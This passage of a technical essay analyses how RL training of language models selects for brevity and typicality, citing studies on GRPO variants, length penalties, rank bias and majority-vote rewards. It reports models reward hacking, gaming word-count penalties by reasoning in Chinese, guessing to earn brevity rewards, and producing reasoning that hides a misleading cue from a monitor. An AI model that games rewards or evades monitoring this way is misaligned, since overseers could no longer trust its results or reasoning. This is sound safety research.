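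*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) comes close. It added easier problems to a standard training set, creating a medium set on which the model initially scored 38% and an easy set on which it scored 49%. Without monitor intervention, all runs on the hard, standard set led to reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking also began significantly later on the easy set. The paper attributes this to easier problems producing more honest successes for training to reinforce. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the hacking rate little, which is some evidence that the easier problems did more than briefly postpone hacking.

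This supports the essay's prediction that easier tasks lead to less hacking, but it does not settle the commenter's question. The test problems were the same throughout, so the hacking rates are comparable, but a comparison at equal capability would also require matching the models' honest success rates. The medium and easy sets were far easier than tasks with success rates of 1.5% or even 25%.

Tests of finished models give mixed evidence on whether hacking increases with task difficulty. In three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more as difficulty increased. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less hacking on a harder programming benchmark than on an easier one, and suggests that hacks were harder to carry out there. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked substantially more than its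 sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, which links hacking to reinforcement learning but does not show how difficulty affects it.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories that involved no hacking to identify a pattern of activations that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the turns before a hack, and moderately suppressing it in Qwen3.6-27B reduced cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished hacking from honest success but not from honest failure, so in that model it may indicate only that the task is going badly.

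## Selecting for brevity

Reinforcement learning often lengthens a reasoning model's answers, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Many developers therefore select attempts for brevity as well as correctness. Length is easy to measure, but it correlates with other properties of an answer, including how much the model checks its work and how fully it explains its reasoning.

### Why training lengthens answers

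Some of the growth in length is useful, because difficult problems take more steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found another cause in how GRPO averages the loss. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, which in effect divides each rollout's advantage by its length. In a group with two successes out of eight, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.00058 per token for a failure of 1,000 tokens, but −0.000058 per token for one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one, which favours long failures. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

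Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as gains in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. Its answers still lengthened while the reward was rising, so the bias accounts for only part of the growth.

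Later studies disagree about how large that part is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as expected from the bias. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that successes and failures contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the bias matters little there. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses one probability ratio for the whole response.

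Changing how the loss is averaged doesn't always stop answers from getting longer. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft model trained with DAPO's loss, which weights every token in the batch equally. Its answers still grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps. They suspect that this loss penalises long failures more heavily but also reinforces long successes more strongly.

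Long answers are not usually better. On 72% of the 2025 AIME questions that this model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, its longer answers were more likely to be wrong. *Re²* (2026) found that models usually did much worse when they continued from the first 20% of a failed attempt than when they started afresh. This suggests that a bad start leads to a long answer that rarely recovers, so selecting short attempts partly selects attempts that began well.

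### Fine-tuning on the shortest success

The simplest method samples several answers to each question and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls this shortest rejection sampling. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule. It selects within each question because taking the shortest answers from the whole pool would leave out difficult questions, which need more steps.

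The rule still favors short answers more strongly on easy questions, because they have more correct attempts to choose from. If a question has c correct attempts, the shortest falls on average at the 1/(c + 1) quantile of the length distribution of correct answers. With 15 correct attempts, that is about the 6th percentile. With only one, there is no choice, so the rule doesn't favor brevity.

### Filtering a larger group

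Shrivastava and colleagues' Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) selects attempts within the reinforcement learning update. For each problem, it samples G attempts and keeps either the k shortest or the k with the highest reward per token. It then computes GRPO's advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the kept rewards alone, and gives the rejected attempts an advantage of zero.

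For example, suppose a group has eight attempts, correct answers earn +1, wrong ones earn −1, and the filter keeps four:

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Reward per 1,000 tokens | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, four shortest | Advantage, four with most reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | +1 | +0.50 | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
| B | 3,000 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 4,000 | +1 | +0.25 | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
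| D | 5,000 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| E | 8,000 | +1 | +0.13 | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| F | 10,000 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 12,000 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 16,000 | −1 | −0.06 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

The length filter does not reward an attempt for being short. B and D are short, but training still makes them less likely. The kept advantages sum to zero, so to a first approximation the update leaves the balance between the short half and the long half unchanged. The filter affects length here mainly because long successes such as E are no longer reinforced, though long failures are no longer penalised either. Fine-tuning on the four shortest attempts would instead make all four more likely.

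When attempts are ranked by reward per token, the longest failure, H, ranks above the other failures, because dividing a negative reward by more tokens brings it closer to zero. H therefore enters the update and receives the whole penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this method directly discourages the late, low-value tokens of long answers, whereas the length filter gives no signal about tokens beyond the end of the longest kept attempt.

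They tested GFPO on Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model fine-tuned on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Training lasted 100 steps with 64 mathematics problems each. The GRPO baseline sampled eight attempts per problem, and GFPO sampled up to 24 but never kept more than eight. These are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Share of GRPO's added length removed |
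|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 4.8% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 29.7% |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44.2% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58.2% |
| Most reward per token, 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 79.5% |
| Adaptive, 4 to 8 of 16 | 72.9% | 11,400 | 46.0% |

Keeping the shortest 4 of 24 responses removed between 46% and 71% of the length that GRPO added, depending on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised the average response length from 10,900 tokens to 14,800, and this filter brought it down to 13,000. That removed 46% of the increase but shortened the average response by only 12%. *Sample More to Think Less* (2026), the conference version of the paper, reports that GFPO took 7% more training time and made the trained model respond about 30% faster.

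Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO. But on AIME 2025 all nine GFPO variants scored below GRPO's 72.4%, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so the tests could easily miss a real loss of that size. GRPO also solved 70% of the problems in at least seven out of ten attempts, compared with 60% to 67% for the GFPO variants examined.

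The adaptive version keeps fewer attempts on easy problems. It estimates difficulty by comparing the average reward in each group with that of earlier problems, then keeps the shortest four attempts for the easiest quarter of problems, six for the next quarter and eight for the rest. On four of the five benchmarks, it removed more of the added length than keeping 6 of 16 attempts did, although it kept slightly more attempts on average.

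Shrivastava and colleagues also divided the AIME 2025 problems into quarters by difficulty. Every method solved 98% or 99% of the easy ones. The adaptive version scored 90.2% on medium problems and 27.0% on very hard ones, against GRPO's 88.4% and 26.6%. On hard problems, keeping 8 of 24 responses matched GRPO's 73.4%, while the adaptive version scored somewhat lower. Each quarter has only seven or eight problems, so these differences are weak evidence for either rule, but the differences in length are larger. Ranking by reward per token made answers to easy problems shorter than they were before reinforcement learning, and removed 56.5% of the added length on very hard problems.

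### Choosing questions by answer length

In *LSPO*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) used answer length to choose questions. After dynamic sampling, their method ranks the remaining questions by average answer length and keeps the 30% with the shortest answers and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles. They argue that short answers show confident, correct reasoning and that long ones show where the model has most to learn.

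Across two models and three training algorithms, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 2.4 points. With one model and algorithm, accuracy was 37.9% without a length filter and 38.6% with the standard version. Moving the upper range down by five percentiles, to 60–90, reduced accuracy to 37.8%. Such a small change is unlikely to completely remove a real benefit, so much of the gain may be chance variation between runs.

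Training on only the 60% of questions with the shortest answers gave an accuracy of 37.7%. Even that version would be a weak way to teach brevity, because it favours questions that need short answers, not shorter answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues judged the trained models by accuracy, so LSPO's effect on length has to be inferred.

### Penalties in the reward

The main alternative to filtering is to lower the reward for long answers. Kimi k1.5 computed a length score for each attempt:

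λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length score λ is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the reward of a correct attempt, so the shortest attempt in the group gains the most and the longest loses the most. A wrong attempt receives λ only if it is negative, so it gets no bonus for being short. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes other methods that penalise only answers above a fixed limit.

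A penalty and a filter treat easy problems differently. If every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward ignores the group, and so does GFPO. If each reward also includes −β × length, where β sets the strength of the penalty, length is the only thing that distinguishes the attempts, and the advantage becomes

A = −(length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

The coefficient β cancels out, so however small the penalty, two correct attempts of 990 and 1,010 tokens would get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as one correct and one wrong attempt. Easy problems that previously had no effect would now train the model only to be brief. Microsoft's reward already penalised long correct answers, so the GFPO results above reflect both a filter and a penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues report that strengthening this penalty in early runs either barely shortened answers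 or reduced accuracy.

Results from other training recipes also suggest caution about length penalties. In *JustRL* (2025), a penalty on overlong answers cut entropy from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that penalizing long correct answers did not improve performance over interrupting long generations.

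### When shortening collapses

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that length penalties on wrong answers lead to *reward collapse*, in which answers become too short to be useful and accuracy drops sharply. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,200 steps, with 16 attempts per problem and a bonus for short correct answers. They then varied β, here the weight of the length term on wrong answers, and measured performance on MATH-500:

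| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Their explanation has two parts. In mixed groups, the penalty steadily pushes wrong answers to be shorter. In groups where every attempt is wrong, the coefficient cancels out, as it does when every attempt is correct, so even a tiny penalty has a strong effect. They also claim that advantages in these groups can grow without limit as the lengths become more similar, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87. Such groups are also uncommon. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time fails all 16 attempts 2.8% of the time.

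A bigger difficulty is that the printed formula for these runs assigns a wrong answer a reward of −β(1 − length/L), where L is the maximum length. A longer wrong answer therefore earns a higher reward, the opposite of the penalty in the theory. Either the formula contains an error or the explanation does not fit the experiment. One of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three runs with β above zero would collapse one time in eight.

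Across all their reward designs, Lee and colleagues also count eight collapses out of eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers, and one out of six without. But the eight must include their version of *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), which gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. The experiments show that several length rewards can ruin this small model, but they are weaker evidence that penalties on wrong answers are the cause.

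The proposed remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers. It compares the length of each answer with a budget set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever accuracy has fallen by two points or more over 100 steps. The reduction gives some protection against the kind of collapse that occurred at β = 0. *Learning When to Stop* (2025), a study of models that reason in internal states instead of text, also found that a penalty confined to correct answers could shorten reasoning but reduce accuracy.

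ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per answer, 62% fewer than before training. The drop in accuracy was mostly on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from one training run. The simpler rule also avoided collapse in one of its two runs, so a single run does not establish that ACOER reliably prevents it.

### What shrinks along with length

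Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence of their models' answers by its function. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning with GRPO increased the text devoted to checking from 1,900 tokens to 3,100, compared with 2,300 under GFPO, which trained on only the shortest 8 of every 24 answers. The text that developed solutions grew from 6,500 tokens to 8,300 under GRPO and 6,600 under GFPO. Checking made up 27% of these two categories under GRPO and 26% under GFPO, so the filter shortened both roughly in proportion. In one geometry problem, the GRPO model calculated the area of a triangle six times, while a model trained on the answers with the highest reward per token calculated it once.

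Removing repeated checks may do no harm. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that an adaptive length penalty reduced redundant checking with minimal loss of accuracy, even outside mathematics. However, *GRPO-LEAD* warns that a length reward can limit a model's ability to revise wrong answers. During training, the number of questions the model answered correctly in every attempt tended to fall, and the length reward accelerated the decline. Neither result measures how many errors the missing checks would have caught.

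Less evidence exists on how selecting for brevity affects stated uncertainty. The studies of GFPO, LSPO and ACOER did not measure how often models expressed doubt or whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Chen and colleagues interpret long answers as a sign of uncertainty, because the model keeps revisiting its reasoning. If they are right, selecting short answers should reduce expressions of doubt, but this is an inference. A test would need to separate brevity's effect from that of ordinary training. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on correctness alone, a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

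The effect on legible reasoning has been the subject of a direct test. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and Kimi's penalty. They first measured *faithfulness*, meaning how much a model's reasoning on one question helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions:

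gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70% of answers without seeing the reasoning and 80% after seeing it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. For example, before training, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level. After training, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. Shorter reasoning did not always lower the gain. Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

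They also measured *monitorability*, meaning whether another model could tell from the reasoning that a misleading cue had changed the answer. When the cue was a user's opinion, monitorability barely fell, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a false statement about what most doctors believed, monitorability fell sharply under the tightest length target, 512 tokens. At that setting, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the answers that went along with it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument.

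These changes in disposition were measured under length limits and penalties, so it is only an inference that GFPO has the same effects. How much monitorability fell depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the final length of that reasoning, so a moderate filter may reduce monitorability less than the 512-token target did.

### Short answers without better reasoning

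A model can answer most briefly by guessing. Suppose it guesses immediately in 10% of its attempts at four-option questions and reasons at length in the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, so each attempt has a 2.5% chance of being a lucky guess. In 16 attempts at a question, the chance of at least one lucky guess is 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or about 33%, and a lucky guess would be the shortest correct answer. If the model were fine-tuned on the shortest correct answer to each question, about a third of the examples would therefore be guesses, although guesses make up a tenth of the attempts.

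GFPO's length filter offers some protection against reinforcing guesses, because GFPO also trains on the wrong guesses that the filter keeps. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are guesses, one of them right, and the filter keeps all four along with four correct reasoned attempts. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong guess gets −1.29, so the average advantage of the guesses is negative. If the filter kept only four attempts, all of them would be guesses, and the correct reasoned attempts would have no influence on training.

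Ranking by reward per token offers less protection against guessing. With rewards of +1 and −1, a short lucky guess ranks first and short wrong guesses rank last, so the filter keeps the lucky guess and drops the failures that would discourage guessing. However, every GFPO variant scored higher than GRPO on GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. That result shows no sign that these models guessed more.

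Models can also stop reasoning without any pressure to be brief. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with plain GRPO learned to give terse answers without reasoning first, and the length of its responses fell almost to zero. Removing the length penalty from the paper's own method, which also rewards reasoning steps, made responses grow until training became unstable.

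A model can also move its work to a part of the response that the rule does not count. ACOER's reward counts only the tokens between the reasoning tags, so a model could earn the bonus by working through the problem in its final answer. Lee and colleagues counted both parts in their results, and the total fell by 62%, so most of the saving was real. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the concluding part of their models' answers stayed within 10% of its original length, which suggests that models trained with GFPO did not move their work there either.

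The effect of a length penalty also depends on the unit of length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software that uses spaces to count words would count a long passage as only a few.

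## Selecting for typicality

An attempt can be typical in three senses. The model may give its text a high probability. It may agree with other samples, usually by reaching the same final answer. Or it may be familiar to human raters because it resembles text they have often read. These senses don't always coincide. If a model usually answers 12 but reasons differently each time, the answer is common but each text that leads to it is improbable.

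Some developers select typical attempts deliberately, because an odd attempt with a high score may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Ordinary reinforcement learning also favours typical attempts, without anyone intending it.

### GRPO and the rarest proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek with GRPO on about 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original.

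To find out why, He and colleagues took the correct proofs from the first 800 training problems and ranked each one by its probability under the original model, relative to the other attempts at the same problem. Training had often raised the probability of the likeliest proofs, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this *rank bias*. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so the proofs whose probability did not rise were not lucky guesses.

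Rare proofs matter most when a model can make many attempts. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, and training raises that chance by a fifth. The success rate for one attempt hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. For a theorem that the model already proves half the time, the same improvement adds ten points to the single-attempt rate but has virtually no effect on the 512-attempt rate, which is already close to 100%.

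Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays slightly less for likely proofs:

r = R · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G)

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and attempts are ranked from most to least likely, starting at 0. Suppose that in a group of eight, only the most likely and least likely attempts are correct. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.97, which give advantages of +1.42 and +2.00. Without the adjustment for rank, both advantages would be +1.73. The software skips groups in which every attempt succeeds, because the rewards in those groups would differ only by how rare each proof was.

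Taking two update steps on each batch also helped, because the likely proofs soon reach GRPO's clipping limit and the later step then acts on the others. Before training, the model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training problems. It solved 7,860 during one pass of GRPO, 8,023 with the unlikeliness reward, and 8,065 with the extra step as well. The improved versions also had a stronger KL penalty, but a control run with only that change did little more than keep the model from falling below its starting level.

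To measure variety directly, He and colleagues also counted the distinct proofs at each training step. The count fell throughout training under ordinary GRPO, but with both changes it fell at first and then recovered. The changes also slightly lowered the success rate when the model had only one or two attempts.

### How one solution crowds out the rest

GRPO's formula gives a rare success the same advantage as a common one, and He and colleagues suspect the optimizer of causing the bias. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point to sampling instead. If a model uses some approach to a problem with probability π, then among K attempts the expected number that use it is

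E[copies] = K · π

In a group of 16 attempts, an approach that the model takes 30% of the time appears 4.8 times on average, and one that it takes 3% of the time appears 0.48 times. Every correct attempt in the group gets the same advantage, so the common approach receives ten times as much total reinforcement on average. The rare approach is missing from 61% of groups and gets no reinforcement from them. The gap between the two therefore tends to widen as training continues.

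Even when two approaches start out equally likely, their probabilities diverge during training. If all 16 attempts are correct, they split exactly eight and eight only 20% of the time, and any other split can give one approach a lead when failures elsewhere continue to produce updates. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy that started with equal probabilities on three correct outputs, and it collapsed onto an arbitrary one, much as in Geodesic's simulations.

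A small policy of this kind is trained on the same problem at every step, whereas a language model is trained on each problem only a few times. For the same feedback to occur in a language model, the winning approach has to be one that many problems share. A general habit, such as always trying algebra first, is therefore a more plausible winner than any particular solution.

The remedy of Lochab and colleagues, UCPO, aims for equal probability on every correct solution. It keeps the total advantage of the correct attempts but moves some of it to the rarer ones. Among n correct attempts, attempt i gets the ordinary advantage multiplied by

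(1 − τ) + τ · n · (1/πᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/πⱼ)

Suppose three correct attempts have relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5. The multipliers are then 0.67, 0.83 and 1.5, which still add up to 3. The paper reports these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
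| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

They also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. This share averaged 18.2% under GRPO and 21.5% under UCPO. Directly rewarding entropy lowered it to 15.4%, so a model can choose its words more randomly and still repeat the same mathematics.

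Both remedies may affect the length of solutions. The probability of a complete text falls with every token, so longer correct solutions tend to count as rarer and be reinforced more. The effect could be large in UCPO's formula. If the tokens of one 1,000-token solution are on average 1% less likely than those of another, the whole text is about 23,000 times less likely, and the rarer solution receives nearly all of the redistributed advantage. These effects are inferred from the formulas, not measured.

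### Rewards for rare, excellent attempts

When rewards have more than two levels, a common mediocre attempt can also crowd out a rare excellent one. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ programs. An incorrect program earned a reward of 0 and a correct one earned its speedup factor, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

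GRPO taught the model to copy programs rather than speed them up. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, and its average reward settled just below 1. The update rule from Geodesic's models may explain why. Under that rule, the push toward each kind of program is its share of the samples multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean. If the faster programs were three times as fast on average, the mean reward at the start would be about 0.30. The push toward unimproved programs would then be 0.235 × 0.70, or 0.165, compared with 0.021 × 2.70, or 0.057, for faster ones.

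Their method, TailRL, maximizes the average logarithm of the probability of exceeding each possible reward level:

J = ∫ log P(reward > t) dt

In practice, the software divides one unit of credit per level among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 1, 1 and 3. Three of them share the credit for levels between 0 and 1, and the last one alone gets the credit for levels between 1 and 3. The totals are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 2.33, so the best attempt gets seven times the weight of a copy instead of three times. (The software then subtracts the group's average.)

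The average reward reached 2.92 with TailRL. The best of 1,024 attempts at a test problem was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times under GRPO. Fewer of the individual programs were correct, so the model had learned riskier habits as well as more productive ones.

TailRL doesn't correct rank bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, it gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, but treats all correct answers to a problem alike. Like the unlikeliness reward and UCPO, it also counts a rare exploit of a flawed test as a rare success. Lean's checker makes such exploits unlikely for proofs. Where the checker is weaker, developers have a reason to prefer typical attempts.

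### Majority votes as rewards

When the right answer is unknown, agreement among a model's attempts can substitute for it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, took the most common answer as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it. It then trained the model on 32 of the attempts with GRPO. The training questions were the benchmark questions themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%.

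A vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong, because wrong attempts often give different answers. If 20% of attempts give the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 5%, the correct one wins. A multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, so wrong attempts are more likely to agree. That may be why gains were small on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. Five of the six main models rose by 1.2 to 4.9 points on it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell by 1.4.

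More votes help only if the model's most likely answer is already the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by too few votes from errors caused by a model whose most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time. The majority is wrong 68% of the time with five votes, and about 95% of the time with 65. Their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings. They acknowledge that it can't detect a confident majority that is wrong.

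*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. It describes a feedback loop in which training rewards the popular wrong answer, making it more popular in the next vote, while correct attempts get no reward.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO's formula makes weak majorities especially influential. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 10 all differ. The four get an advantage of +1.73 each, and the correct two get −0.58. If 12 attempts had agreed, each would have got only +0.58. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up.

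Selection can also consider more than the final answer. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) link attempts by their answers, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence, then look for the most cohesive cluster. They show that a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group if the minority is cohesive enough. The rule still selects for agreement, so a cohesive group of attempts that share a misconception could also win.

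### Replacing attempts that disagree with the batch

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement in the model's internal activations, which it records at the last token of each attempt. It pairs attempts at the same prompt and computes the direction from the lower-scoring attempt's activations to those of the higher-scoring one. A small network, retrained at every step, compresses these directions so that they line up as closely as possible. The consensus is the average of the compressed directions, weighted by the differences in reward.

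Each pair gets a deviation score of 1 minus the cosine similarity between its direction and the consensus, and an attempt's score is the sum of its pairs' scores. The software replaces the most extreme attempts with others from the same prompt. Half the time it uses the highest-scoring attempt that remains, and otherwise it picks one of the rest at random.

The gains over GRPO in mathematics were small, from 39.8% to 40.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 54.8% to 55.9% for a larger one. In dialogue, where a learned reward model scores the attempts and makes more mistakes, a judge's average rating of the smaller model rose from 0.835 to 0.889. This rating measures dispositions, because it covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

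Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted 5% of the rewards, and the corrupted attempts were concentrated among those with high deviation scores. This noise reduced accuracy in mathematics by 2.2 points with GeoAlign and 2.8 with GRPO. The test suits the method well, however, because swapping a right and a wrong score reverses the direction between two attempts. But reward hacking is often systematic. If many attempts in a batch use the same trick, the trick helps define the consensus, and honest attempts may become the outliers.

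Adding up the deviations also puts rare successes at risk of being replaced. In a group of 16 with one correct attempt, that attempt belongs to 15 pairs and each wrong one belongs to a single pair. If every pair deviates by 0.1, the success scores 1.5 and each failure scores 0.1. If the software replaced the success, only failures would remain and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Averaging the deviations would avoid this, but it gave lower accuracy (39.5%) in the GeoAlign experiments. The GeoAlign paper reports that the method preserved variety as measured by pass@k, so such losses may be uncommon in practice.

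### Raters' preference for familiar text

When people supply the scores, typicality can enter through their judgement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, partly because it is easier to read, and that this preference narrows what models write. They express the reward as

r = r_true + α · log π_ref

where r_true is the real quality of a response and π_ref its probability under a model that has had no such training. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct. If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a margin of 0.07.

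Combining this reward with a KL penalty of strength β gives a best policy proportional to

π_ref^γ · exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, the original probabilities are therefore raised to the power γ. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a response that was twice as likely as another becomes about 100 times as likely.

This illustration probably overstates the effect. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from per-token log-likelihoods, but the formula for the best policy uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the estimate applies to an average over tokens, the equivalent α for a 100-token response is 0.0057, and γ is about 1.06. There is good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but how much this changes a model must be measured separately.

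*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* identifies the KL penalty as the cause instead, because it leads a model to overweight majority opinions. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one viewpoint to another, and the model originally expressed both equally often. Under the usual model of preferences, the favoured viewpoint earns a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy expresses that viewpoint 58 times as often as the other. The paper reports that models trained on preferences reflect a narrower range of societal perspectives. It proposes separating the part of the penalty that keeps the model close to the original from the part that keeps it varied, so that developers can strengthen the second part alone.

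Narrowing isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. When variety is lost, prompting can sometimes recover some of it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, their creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request. The models could still write unusual responses but had lost the disposition to do so unprompted.

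### The safety case for ordinary behaviour

The best argument for typicality comes from a theoretical design called a *quantilizer*. It ranks a system's ordinary actions by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. An action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so

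expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes disaster at most one time in ten thousand. The bound holds even if the score is badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful. A system that always takes the top-scoring action has no such protection, because that action might be disastrous.

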